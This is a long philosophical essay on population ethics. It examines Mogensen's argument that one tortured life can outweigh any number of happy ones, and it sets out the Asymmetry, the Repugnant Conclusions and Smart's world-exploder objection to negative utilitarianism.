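Suppose you could add one person to the world who would spend her whole life in torment, along with as many blissfully happy people as you liked. Someone who accepts a finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness will say that some number of happy people would make up for her suffering, while a lexical threshold view implies that no number would.

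People usually defend this view by describing torture, which is unlikely to persuade a reader who has taken in the description and still disagrees. Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024) gives a better argument, deriving the view from five premises that each look fairly modest. Mogensen doesn't claim that anyone should accept the result, and he spends most of the paper working out the drawbacks of rejecting it.

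Mogensen's version of the view is that some lives, taken as a whole, are so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it. A woman who has an hour of agony in eighty otherwise happy years doesn't have such a life. Many suffering-focused writers apply the view to single experiences instead, so even her hour of agony might be too bad for any amount of happiness to make up for. Some objections work against their version but not against Mogensen's.

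### The premises

Three of the premises are about comparing populations in general:

- **Completeness:** given any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** the principle that Temkin gives up, applied here to "at least as good as".
- **Separability:** people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. If one colony on Mars would be better than another, it would still be better if a million people lived on Venus either way.

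The other two are about particular kinds of lives. Call a life mildly bad if it is almost, but not quite, worth living.

- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.
- **The outweighing premise:** however many good lives we add to the world, and however good they are, adding enough mildly bad lives along with them makes the world worse.

The torture premise is appealing because many people can't believe that any number of slightly disappointing lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of uninterrupted agony. The outweighing premise is based on the thought that no lives are so wonderful that we should accept, for their sake, any number of people whose lives aren't worth living. Mogensen admits that some people will be less sure of this when the lives are only just not worth living, but he expects many to still accept it.

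### From three tortured lives to one

To keep the numbers small, suppose that three tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life must then be worse than any number of them too. Assume the opposite, and a contradiction follows:

1. If the claim about a single tortured life is false, there is some number of mildly bad lives, say 1,000, that one tortured life is not worse than.
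2. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as 1,000 mildly bad lives.
3. Add a tortured life to both sides. By separability, two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and 1,000 mildly bad ones.
4. Go back to line 2 and add 1,000 mildly bad lives to both sides. One tortured life and 1,000 mildly bad ones are at least as good as 2,000 mildly bad ones.
5. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 mildly bad ones.
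6. Another round of the same steps shows that three tortured lives are at least as good as 3,000 mildly bad ones.

But we supposed that three tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, so line 1 must be false. The same procedure works if we start from ten billion tortured lives, though it takes many more rounds. Roughly, if lives contribute to the value of a world independently of one another, a group of tortured lives can be worse than any number of mildly bad lives only if each life in the group is worse than any number of them on its own.

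The happy people come in only now. Take the world as it is and add a trillion blissful lives:

7. By the outweighing premise, some number of mildly bad lives, say a quadrillion, would spoil this addition. The world with the trillion blissful lives and the quadrillion mildly bad ones is worse than the world as it was.
8. One tortured life is worse than a quadrillion mildly bad ones, as lines 1 to 6 established.
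9. By separability, the world with the trillion blissful lives and one tortured life is worse than the world with the trillion blissful lives and the quadrillion mildly bad ones.
10. By transitivity, the world with the trillion blissful lives and one tortured life is worse than the world as it was.

Starting with more blissful people doesn't change the conclusion. It may then take more mildly bad lives to keep the addition in line 7 from being an improvement, but one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.

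By this result, if even one of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in the earlier example has a tortured life, adding that being together with the 10³⁵ happy ones makes the world worse, so the suffering doesn't have to be astronomical. Anyone who relies on this view to call an s-risk bad overall must also call nearly every large future bad overall, although a future with more victims is worse.

### Denying the torture premise

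The most obvious way to resist the argument is to deny the torture premise, as a classical utilitarian would. If a tortured life scores −100 and a mildly bad one −1, ten billion tortured lives total −10¹², and a trillion and one mildly bad lives are worse. This view implies what philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that for any ten billion people in lifelong agony, some larger population of people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse. Applying a finite exchange rate to happy lives doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the comparison includes no happy lives.

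Tim Mulgan, who discussed the conclusion in a 2002 paper, finds it at least as repugnant as Parfit's original. Mogensen reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who also write on population ethics, can't see what is repugnant about it. Part of the disagreement may be about what a mildly bad life is like. If the lives of most comfortable people today are barely worth living, a mildly bad life is a little worse than theirs, and it's very hard to believe that any number of such lives could be worse than ten billion lives of agony. If a life has to be fairly miserable before it stops being worth living, the conclusion is easier to accept.

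There is also a positive argument for rejecting the torture premise, which applies Norcross's series of slightly milder pains to whole lives. *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (Baker 2024) starts with a long life of constant agony. Each later life is either half a second shorter or very slightly less painful, and the last is a single second of barely noticeable pain. If the torture premise is true, the series must contain two neighbouring lives such that no number of lives like the better one would be worse than a single life like the worse one. Ten billion lives that fall just short of hellish would then be no worse than one hellish life. Baker thinks this is plainly false, and points out that Mogensen doesn't discuss the objection. Giving up completeness wouldn't avoid the objection, because the proof doesn't assume it.

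Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) makes a similar case for Parfit's original conclusion about barely good lives. He says that four lines of argument support it, while the opposition relies on a bare intuition that several factors may distort. If he is right, intuitions about vast numbers of barely bad lives deserve some suspicion too, which is a reason to doubt the torture premise but not to think it false.

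### Giving up completeness

Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations are too different to rank. He can't take seriously giving up transitivity, and he is almost as reluctant to give up separability, because of Parfit's point about Egyptology.

Without completeness, line 2 of the derivation fails, because one tortured life might be neither worse than 1,000 mildly bad ones nor at least as good. But lines 7 to 10 still work if we replace the one tortured life with the three we started from. So there is some number of tortured lives that no number of good lives can make up for.

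This weaker result could still matter if the number is large. Suppose it is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example. Mogensen cites an estimate, which its author considers conservative, that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. If each of them had more than a one in a billion billion chance of a tortured life, the expected number of tortured lives would exceed ten billion.

In a footnote, Mogensen shows that even without completeness, adding one tortured life along with any number of blissful ones is never at least as good as adding nobody. It may be worse, or the two options may be impossible to rank, but no number of blissful lives makes the addition an improvement.

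Incomplete rankings also have a problem. If I can't rank options A and B, it seems reasonable to swap A for B. I might then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, which I can't rank against B either, and end up with something worse than I started with.

One could also reject the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion without accepting the torture premise, by saying that ten billion tortured lives are neither better nor worse than a vast number of mildly bad ones. This is consistent, but it requires incompleteness. If the tortured lives were at least as good as some number of mildly bad lives, adding one more mildly bad life would make the second group worse than the tortured lives, which is the conclusion we were trying to avoid.

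If we accept this position but keep the outweighing premise, a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful people it also contains, is still not at least as good as one in which all sentient life disappears immediately. Mogensen expects that people who disliked the original result will dislike this one too.

### Ants, cod and chickens

The remaining premise is the outweighing premise. Denying it means believing that some lives are so good that enough of them make up for any number of mildly bad ones.

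A theory called lexical total utilitarianism shows how this could work. It gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. Each kind of score is added up across lives, and the trivial totals matter only when the important totals are equal. An excellent life might score (1, 0), a mildly bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−1, 0). One excellent life and a quadrillion mildly bad ones then total (1, −10¹⁵), which is better than the (0, 0) of adding nobody. The theory keeps the torture premise, since a tortured life is still worse than any number of mildly bad ones. But two excellent lives and one tortured life total (1, 0), which is also better than adding nobody, so happy lives can make up for a tortured one.

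The theory avoids both Mogensen's result and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that no number of mildly bad lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. To Baker, it seems that a population with any number of heavenly lives and 10¹⁰⁰ times as many barely bad lives would not be good. Baker also quotes Mogensen's later remark that a claim like the theory's "may well strike us most repugnant of all".

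Mildly bad lives may not be rare among animals, even if they are among humans. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, a small deep-sea fish. Many animals produce enormous numbers of young, almost all of which die early. A cod may have a million or more fry in her lifetime, and if the population is stable, only about two grow up to replace their parents. A fry that dies painfully after a few days probably has more pain than pleasure, but its life may be only slightly bad because it is so short and the fry's mind is perhaps so rudimentary. Southan adds in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, that such lives are too short to count as truly tortured.

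The same may be true of chickens raised for meat. American farms produced nearly nine billion of them in 2007 and typically slaughtered them at four to eight weeks old. In one study, about 28% had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk nevertheless judged that these birds on average have lives worth living. Mogensen expects that any error in their judgment is small. Many people who have seen the sheds would disagree, and if they are right that the birds' lives are very bad, the example no longer tests the outweighing premise.

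If the outweighing premise is true, enough of these animals would make the world bad on balance, however good human lives became. The premise doesn't specify how many are enough, so one could accept it and still think that 10,000 trillion ants are too few. If the premise is false, an optimist can claim that the best human lives make up for all the animals' lives, without having to count the animals.

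I find it hard to see why a fry's pain should stop adding up just because the total is compared with human achievements. Baker has a similar worry and suspects that any appeal the example has comes from an objectionable form of speciesism. A defender can consistently reply that the ranking depends on what a life contains, not on its species. But then a human infant who lived only a few painful minutes would count as little as the fry, which few parents would welcome.

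The outweighing premise also matters for natural s-risks. Suppose settlers spread fish and insects across a million planets and build one flourishing human civilisation. On the two-number theory, the civilisation makes the whole outcome good no matter how many planets are filled with short-lived animals, as long as the animals' lives are only mildly bad. On a classical utilitarian view, whether the outcome is good depends on whether total happiness exceeds total suffering.

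### Accepting the result

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of accepting his conclusion is that it seems to favour extinction. Some future people will almost certainly have dreadful lives. If no amount of good can make up for even one such life, it would apparently be better if nobody else were ever born. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) calls a more violent version of this objection the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise suffering.

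One could set the threshold so low that no life has ever crossed it. An ordinary future might then be acceptable, while a future containing some new and worse kind of torture would not. This would suit someone who worries about s-risks and wants humanity to survive. But they would need to explain why the threshold should lie below even the worst lives in history, some of which consisted of little except disease and abuse. Mogensen suspects that such versions of the view may be theoretical curiosities.

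The conclusion also doesn't settle what anyone should do, because it only ranks outcomes. Mogensen notes that people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that have nothing to do with how good future lives would be. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding adds that the view compares terrible lives with good ones but doesn't cover other bad things, such as murder, violated rights and frustrated wishes. Someone could therefore accept the view and still hold that killing everybody would be even worse than letting the terrible lives happen. Vinding also points out that humans might one day abolish suffering, in which case their survival could prevent more terrible lives than it causes.

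These replies block the step from the view to a policy of extinction, but they work less well against the case of voluntary extinction. If everybody freely decided to have no children, nobody would be murdered, and the view implies that this would be better than a future with a trillion blissful people and one tortured person, unless some other good or bad also counts. This would not trouble Vinding, who doubts that voluntary extinction would be bad. A reader who thinks it would be a tragedy has a reason to reject one of the premises.

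The view would be easier to support if its verdict on a single tortured life seemed right when we thought about it directly. Some philosophers think Le Guin's story of Omelas shows that it does. Mogensen thinks readers who side with the citizens who walk away are objecting to how the city treats the child, not ranking outcomes. He imagines instead that the child lives in a far-off country and her suffering contributes nothing to the city, but rescuing her would destroy it. In this case, he no longer feels that the city must be sacrificed.

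Vinding objects to this test for two reasons. The child in the story is hungry, filthy and alone, which is horrific but far from the worst suffering possible, so a defender could set the threshold at much worse suffering than hers. Destroying a city may also be bad for reasons unrelated to the value of happy lives. He suggests starting from a world with nobody in it and asking whether it would be better to create both the happy people and the miserable one. This test is fairer, but people still disagree about the answer. Baker considers one hellish life together with ten trillion heavenly ones and thinks the population seems good overall.

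### Where is the threshold?

Other critics attack the idea of a threshold directly. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord describes a series like Norcross's that goes from a million people in extreme agony down to one pinprick. If each step makes the suffering only a finite number of times less bad, then the agony is only a finite number of times as bad as the pinprick. A happy year surely makes up for a pinprick, so enough happiness makes up for the agony, unless additional happiness at some point stops adding value.

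Ord concludes that a defender must accept one of three odd claims. Either a barely detectable increase in intensity makes suffering infinitely worse, or one more pinprick does, or there is some improvement, however small, that no amount of extra happiness could bring about.

Knutsson (2016) answers that a defender can say some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains without calling it "infinitely worse". This avoids a puzzling use of infinity, but it is just as strange that one pain could be worse than any number of nearly identical, slightly milder ones.

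His better reply is that the threshold may be blurred. Some people are bald and others are not, yet no single hair seems to make the difference. Similarly, agony may be beyond compensation and a pinprick not, without any precise intensity at which this changes. Blurring makes the view less arbitrary, since nobody has to name the intensity. But the defender must still deny that every step in the series is clearly acceptable. For some neighbouring pains, it won't be clearly true that ten billion people with the milder pain are worse off, taken together, than one person with the slightly more severe pain. Baker would say it is clearly true for every such pair.

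Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If no amount of happiness could be worth more than a million units, happiness could make up for 500,000 units of suffering but not for two million. This view doesn't require a sudden break anywhere on the scale of pain. It also gives torture no special status, because enough pinpricks would add up to two million units too.

A ceiling on the value of happiness also conflicts with separability, because the value of a new happy life then depends on how many there already are. Suppose the ceiling is a million units. A planet whose happy inhabitants are together worth 900,000 units and whose one mildly unhappy inhabitant counts for −1 is clearly good. But in a universe of two million such planets, none of which affects any other, the happiness is worth at most a million units while the unhappiness counts for −2,000,000. The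 universe is therefore bad, even though every planet in it would be good on its own.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, offers counterexamples in which the same people exist whichever option is chosen. In one, the choice is between giving everybody a century of bliss followed by a pinprick and giving one person a century of torture and everybody else a century of feeling nothing. A negative utilitarian who simply adds up pain must choose the torture if the population is large enough. A lexical threshold view avoids this, because on that view torture is worse than any number of pinpricks.

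Gustafsson raises another case against lexical views. In one outcome, everybody has a century of bliss, but one person also has the briefest and mildest pain that still counts as severe. In the other, everybody has a century of pain that falls just short of severe. On the lexical view, the second outcome is better. I think this is a very serious objection to a sharp threshold for experiences.

Vinding answers it in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He suggests that the threshold might separate mild discomfort from real pain. This makes the century in the second option sound less dreadful, but it means giving up the idea that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation. He also argues that nearly every theory has a sharp break somewhere. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks that one barely noticeable pain is worse than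 any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences aren't bad, so it's no surprise that a billion of them don't add up to something bad, whereas the pains just below the threshold are terrible. Finally, he replies that Gustafsson's case doesn't apply to blurred thresholds. This answer has the same strengths and weaknesses as Knutsson's.

Vinding then turns the method against classical utilitarianism. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. In the first, everybody feels nothing for a century. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, and everybody else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure at the end. If there are enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's torture, and the classical utilitarian has to choose the second outcome, in which everybody is tortured. A classical utilitarian may answer that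 people recoil because they can't imagine pleasure as intense as torture. That may be right, but it doesn't make the choice much easier to accept.

Ord considers his strongest objection to be that views like these can be worse for everyone. People accept some suffering for greater happiness, and forbidding this harms the people such views are meant to protect. Knutsson replies that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym, either involve no real suffering or prevent more of it later. This answers the gym example, but it doesn't cover a woman who would gladly go through an hour of agony for fifty extra years of joy. If no amount of joy can compensate for that hour, her choice makes things worse, even if it affects nobody else.

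This objection does not apply to Mogensen's version, which starts from how well each life goes as a whole. If the fifty years make her life better for her, they have already made up for the hour. His view rules out compensation only between different people.

It does share another problem with all lexical views, which is how to handle risk. Mogensen mentions Huemer's argument that such views lead to absurd results when outcomes are uncertain, but sets it aside because the torture premise already has the same feature. Every newborn has some small chance of a terrible life. If any chance of such a life outweighs any amount of good, having a child always makes things worse in expectation. If chances below, say, one in a million don't count, then millions of couples can each have a child without making things worse, although together they can expect to produce several terrible lives.

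### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Rejecting lexical thresholds and adding everything up on one scale also has an unwelcome implication, which Arrhenius named in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003). Ten billion excellent lives, each at +100, total 10¹². A second population contains ten billion tortured lives at −100 and many lives at +1, which are barely worth living. It reaches the same total with two trillion of these barely good lives, and one more makes it better. A classical utilitarian must therefore prefer a world with ten billion people in torment to a world in which everybody flourishes, if enough other people have lives barely worth living.

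A lexical threshold view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion because, on that view, barely good lives can't make up for the torment. So does the two-number theory, on which trivial goods never outweigh a terrible life. A view that gives happiness no weight avoids it too, but if it adds up suffering in the ordinary way, it still faces the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy four other conditions, each of which he treats as a requirement on an adequate theory. One condition is, roughly, that an outcome doesn't get worse if everyone in it becomes better off and some people with good lives join them.

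So it's no use looking for a theory that agrees with every judgement about these cases. Two of Baker's own judgements conflict if we accept separability and transitivity. Baker finds it plausible that enough hellish lives would ruin any outcome, however many heavenly lives it contained, but also thinks that ten trillion heavenly lives and one hellish life would be good overall. If the second judgement is right, the two principles imply that a billion copies of that population, with 10²² heavenly lives and a billion hellish ones, would be good too. The same goes for any number of copies, so no number of hellish lives is enough to ruin every outcome.

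We can't settle this by describing the cases more fully. Dwelling on the tortured person makes it seem more monstrous to accept her life for the sake of other people's happiness, but thinking about ten trillion people who love their lives makes it seem stranger that one unlucky person could make it better for none of them to exist. Both descriptions can be accurate. There was no such opposing judgement in the case of the woman in agony or the world that contained only torment.

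Norcross and Ord distrust judgements about numbers too large to picture. If we share their distrust, we have reason to doubt the torture premise, but also the outweighing premise and the claim that ten trillion happy lives are enough. This doesn't favour one theory unless we already have a view about which of these judgements our imagination distorts most.

Baker appeals to simplicity instead. If lexical views have nearly as many unacceptable implications as classical utilitarianism's way of adding up welfare, then perhaps we should prefer the simpler theory, as scientists do. Yet that theory seems to require us to create a vast number of people with barely good lives rather than relieve the extreme suffering of people who already exist, and Baker won't accept this. Baker therefore entertains the idea that the barely good lives would be the better outcome, but denies that anyone ought to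 choose it.

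## An empty universe or a mixed one: is great suffering worse than no one existing?

An empty universe never contains any sentient life. A mixed universe contains 10³² people, of whom 99% have wonderful lives and 1% live in constant agony. Is the mixed universe worse than the empty one?

A classical utilitarian will say the mixed universe is far better. Anyone whose exchange rate is above 99 to 1, or who holds a lexical threshold view, will prefer the empty one.

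All of these people would spare the 10³⁰ people in agony if they could do so without affecting anybody else, and all would prefer an empty universe to a torment world. They disagree about the 9.9 × 10³¹ wonderful lives that the empty universe lacks. A classical utilitarian considers their absence an enormous loss. Many people who work on s-risks think it is no loss at all, because there is nobody to miss those lives.

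This matters in practice because whatever helps humanity survive and spread through space may make both good lives and lives of agony more likely. People who regard an empty universe as a tragedy have much more reason to accept some risk of agony to avoid it than people who regard it as harmless.

Knutsson distinguishes the process of dying out, which may involve a great deal of suffering, from the condition of being extinct, which nobody experiences. Our empty universe differs from extinction in that nobody dies, so the comparison leaves out most of what makes the end of humanity frightening to people alive now.

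Vinding's critique of MacAskill separates the question of whether happy lives make a universe better at all from the question of whether they can make up for terrible lives. If happy lives add nothing, we don't need to ask about exchange rates or thresholds.

### Is a missing happy life a loss?

The Asymmetry implies that the happy lives add nothing. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes two versions of it. On the normative version, we have a strong moral reason not to create a person if her life would be miserable, but the fact that her life would be happy gives us no moral reason to create her. On the evaluative version, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy life does not make it better. Only the evaluative version is about outcomes, so only it ranks our two universes. It implies that the mixed universe is worse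 than the empty one, because the 10³⁰ lives of agony make it worse and the happy lives do not make it better.

Many people find the Asymmetry intuitive. The philosopher John Broome argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it attractive. He points out that nobody who calculates the value of safer roads counts the happiness of all the survivors' future descendants, although it would usually be far greater than the survivors' own.

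The simplest justification is that a person who never exists has no complaint. A drowning stranger can object if you fail to rescue him, and so can someone you create whose life is miserable. But if you decide not to have a child who would have been happy, that child never exists and so can't object.

This explanation faces the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, or wait and have a different child who will be very happy. Waiting would be no burden to her, and almost everyone thinks she should wait. Yet if she doesn't wait, the moderately happy child has no complaint, because he would otherwise never have existed, and the very happy child never exists to have one.

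Frick's own defence, which he later published as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), tries to avoid this problem. He thinks our reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing, much as the reason to keep a promise depends on having made one. We should not make a promise that we will be unable to keep, but we have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we should treat one another justly, but nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can be just to each other.

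The argument behind the comparison goes roughly like this:

1. A person's happiness matters because the person matters.
2. She matters because of what she is like. For instance, things can go well or badly for her, and she can choose her own ends.
3. Somebody who never exists isn't like anything.
4. So when a happy person never comes into existence, nothing has happened that should concern us.

Frick adds that if we are going to create one of two people, we should create the one for whose sake we can do better. The woman choosing when to conceive should therefore wait, although she has no duty to have a child at all.

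Richard Chappell objects in *Against Conditional Beneficence* that the same argument would work equally well for misery. If a person who would have been miserable never exists, there is nobody whose escape we could be pleased about, so her potential misery would be no reason to avoid creating her. Frick answers that the reason comes from the world in which she would exist and suffer, and counts against bringing that world about. Chappell then asks why a person's happiness doesn't count in favour of the world in which she would exist and flourish. He finds no argument in Frick against such reasons, and thinks Frick has built the Asymmetry into his premises by considering only what people might lament.

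A defender can reply that morality is about what we owe to people, and that we can't wrong somebody by failing to create her. This supports the normative version fairly well but the evaluative version much less well, since one outcome may be better than another even if nobody could complain about the worse one. Frick derives the evaluative version from the normative one by explaining the value of outcomes in terms of our reasons for choosing them. Anyone who thinks that the value of outcomes explains our reasons will reject this step, and the comparison between the universes depends on it.

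Chappell also finds the comparison with promises disrespectful. A broken promise is bad and a kept promise is neutral, so making promises can do no good in itself. If people are like promises, he argues, it is never good in itself that a person exists. Frick can answer that people matter very much once they exist, and that this is why their happiness matters. A couple can adore their two children without thinking that anything went wrong when they didn't have a third. That seems right, but the couple are probably also glad, for the children's own sake, that their two children were born, and the Asymmetry makes this gladness hard to explain.

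MacAskill thinks that any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. Vinding replies that some arguments support only the first conclusion. For example, on one theory of well-being, often associated with Epicurus, happiness is only freedom from pain, craving and frustration. An empty universe already has no pain, craving or frustration, so filling it with contented people would not improve it. This is a counterexample to MacAskill's claim, but it will persuade only people who already doubt that joy is more than the absence of trouble.

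MacAskill also imagines some happy children going on to live rewarding lives full of love, and finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better because they exist. Vinding points out that these children are already alive. Most defenders of the Asymmetry agree that it is good for existing children to go on being happy, but deny that it would have been bad if the children had never been conceived.

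Surveys don't settle the matter. In a comment on Vinding's critique, one of Caviola's co-authors described another pilot, in which 101 people rated the creation of a happy or an unhappy person from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). The average was 4.4 for the happy person, barely above neutral, and 1.4 for the unhappy one. This looks like strong support for the Asymmetry, whereas the main experiments found that people treat the two cases alike. The co-author attributed the pilot's result mainly to the question's wording, which involved a magical machine, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one study.

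On the evaluative version, happy lives count for nothing, so the universe would still be worse than an empty one if we replaced the 10³⁰ people in agony with one person whose life is only just not worth living. Mogensen's argument required a tortured life to reach this result. Even many suffering-focused people may dislike this consequence. Some philosophers, such as Nick Beckstead, think the happiness of people in the far future is itself a powerful reason to avoid extinction, and they are likely to see the consequence as a decisive objection.

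One response is that happy lives can cancel misery but can never raise a universe's value above zero. The mixed universe would then be exactly as good as the empty one. However, this gives up separability, because adding a happy person on Mars would improve things if somebody on Venus were miserable but make no difference if everybody there were happy.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how the Asymmetry could hold from the point of view of the person created. On the view he discusses, a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better for her than never existing. This requires comparing a person's life with her never having existed, which many philosophers think is impossible.

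### Happiness as a permission

Even if creating happy people is never a duty, their happiness may help make creating them permissible. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) distinguishes reasons that can make an act a duty from reasons that can only make it permissible. If you could save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing your legs, your interest in keeping your legs would make it permissible to refuse, but it wouldn't make refusing a duty. Pummer thinks happiness plays a similar role when we create people. The suffering in a new life is a reason not to create it, and the happiness in that life can defeat this reason without making it a duty to create that life.

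Without such permissions, the Asymmetry would seem to forbid having children. Suppose you can create Amy, who would have a 99% chance of sixty happy years and a 1% chance of six months of suffering and nothing else. If the possible suffering counts against creating her and the possible happiness doesn't count in favor, you must not create her, however good her prospects. Pummer avoids this conclusion by allowing the large chance of happiness to justify the small risk of suffering, and says he follows Teruji Thomas in this. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), Thomas looks for a complete theory that includes the Asymmetry and handles uncertainty plausibly. The principles he proposes reduce choices under uncertainty to choices with known outcomes, and choices that affect many people to choices that affect one.

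The mixed universe raises the harder question of whether one person's happiness can justify another person's suffering. Pummer describes a button that would create Albert, who will be happy for sixty years, and Zara, whose whole life will be six months of suffering. Many people think it would be wrong to press it. But Pummer also thinks it would be permissible to create billions of very happy people and one who is only slightly miserable. More tentatively, he thinks this would be permissible even if that one person suffered for sixty years, though not if the others were only slightly happy.

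Pummer accepts the normative Asymmetry, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to rejecting every mixed universe. He declines to say which outcomes are better. His example also has billions of happy people for each miserable one, whereas the universe in our example has 99. Someone could agree with him about his example and still think it would be monstrous to create the universe in ours.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

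The best-known argument against giving suffering priority is about destroying a world that already exists. It was aimed at a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. In a passage reprinted on the page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is doing well anyway. He did not think this was a matter for rational argument.

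In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If our only duty is to minimise suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would obviously be wicked, and called the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". He applied the same reasoning to ordinary murder, since the toothache and illness a man has ahead of him usually outweigh the brief pain of a stiletto in his back.

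Smart admitted that the example doesn't quite refute Popper, because Popper also believed in tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and the ruler looks like a tyrant. Smart replied that tyranny is bad mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the weapon goes off. This reply works only if resisting tyranny doesn't matter in itself, and Popper didn't have to accept that.

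Ingemar Hedenius had already published a version of the argument in Swedish in 1955, as a problem for his own view that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance. Negative utilitarians have been responding to it since. For example, Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that it will not require ending all sentient life.

Knutsson argued in 2019 that classical utilitarians face an equally serious objection. Suppose ten billion people live in a paradise without suffering, each with a welfare of 100. Somebody could painlessly kill them all and replace them with ten billion and one people who are just as happy. Total welfare would rise from 10¹² to 10¹² + 100, so classical utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because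 of such replacement cases, but philosophers have since given these cases little attention while continuing to repeat Smart's objection.

In some cases, classical utilitarianism recommends killing everybody and replacing them, while negative utilitarianism forbids it. If the new population would have vastly more happiness and also vastly more suffering, classical utilitarianism requires the replacement as long as total happiness minus total suffering goes up. It could therefore require someone to kill everyone on a peaceful planet to make room for our mixed universe.

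Knutsson thinks this is worse than what negative utilitarianism implies, because killing to prevent something bad is generally easier to justify than killing to produce something good. A police officer may shoot a man to stop him from murdering somebody, but not to make room for happier people. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the officer shoots an attacker, while Smart's ruler kills innocent people who want to live. Knutsson's more modest conclusion, that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, is better supported. Even readers who reject both theories because they would permit mass murder can accept it.

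Smart's case also combines the claim that it would be better if nobody existed with the claim that the ruler may bring this about. The second claim follows from the first only with a further premise, that people may always do whatever has the best outcome. Most moral theories reject this premise. They forbid murdering one patient to save five others with the patient's organs, even if the outcome would be better. So, as with Mogensen's conclusion, someone can think the empty universe is better and still hold that nobody may destroy the mixed one.

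Even people who accept the premise have practical reasons not to try to destroy humanity. Knutsson mentions that wild animals would go on suffering without humans, that another civilisation might evolve and do worse, and that people with unusual values achieve more by cooperating with others. But these reasons depend on circumstances, and Smart can stipulate a case in which none of them applies.

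The ruler example is a worse problem for someone who gives happiness no weight than for someone who accepts the Asymmetry. The Asymmetry concerns people who don't exist yet, but the ruler would kill existing people, many of whom would lose decades of happiness that Frick thinks we have reason to protect. A consequentialist who held the Asymmetry would count this loss, but would still have to use the weapon if it prevented enough future agony.

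We therefore can't learn much about which universe is better from our horror at the ruler. Killing everybody would be just as wicked even if the empty universe were better, provided that people have a right not to be murdered.

### Risking agony for a pure benefit

Knutsson approached the subject differently in 2025, without a theory of value and without the weapon. He asked when one person may expose another to a risk. His argument can be set out in five steps:

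1. Exposing other people to a risk of severe harm needs a justification, even if the harm never happens.
2. The justification has to be stronger if they have not consented, if somebody else would get the benefit, or if the person who decides is also the one who gains.
3. It is especially hard to justify the risk if the benefit is a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.
4. An attempt to fill space with happy people would expose others to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for a pure benefit that would go to somebody else.
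5. So people who want to create happy lives should generally limit themselves to measures that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

The first two steps describe how people ordinarily think about danger. It is wrong to encourage a small child to play on a cliff, even if the child comes home safely. An old hermit who swims in a dangerous lake for pleasure does nothing comparably wrong, because he risks only his own life. It would be much worse for me to risk your life to make myself a fortune.

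Knutsson supports the third step with two cases. In the first, you find a badly injured person who will be in chronic pain unless a doctor sees her soon. You drive her to the hospital faster and less carefully than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right. In the second, you drive the same way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense, which seems wrong.

The cases differ in duration, since chronic pain may last for decades and a more intense pleasure may last for an hour. In a fairer comparison, you would be rushing to deliver a pill that will give a contented woman decades of bliss, as good for her as chronic pain would be bad. The second drive then looks less outrageous. Many people would still think that the injured woman has a claim to the driver's help and the pedestrians' patience that the contented woman lacks.

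Pure benefits are rarer than they seem. Entertainment relieves boredom and convenience spares people frustration, so neither is a pure benefit in this sense. Knutsson's main example of a pure benefit is the happiness of a person who would not otherwise have existed. He denies that it is a disaster if a planet stays lifeless. Nobody there is lonely, bored or deprived, so settling it with happy people might be good, but it would not relieve anyone of a hardship.

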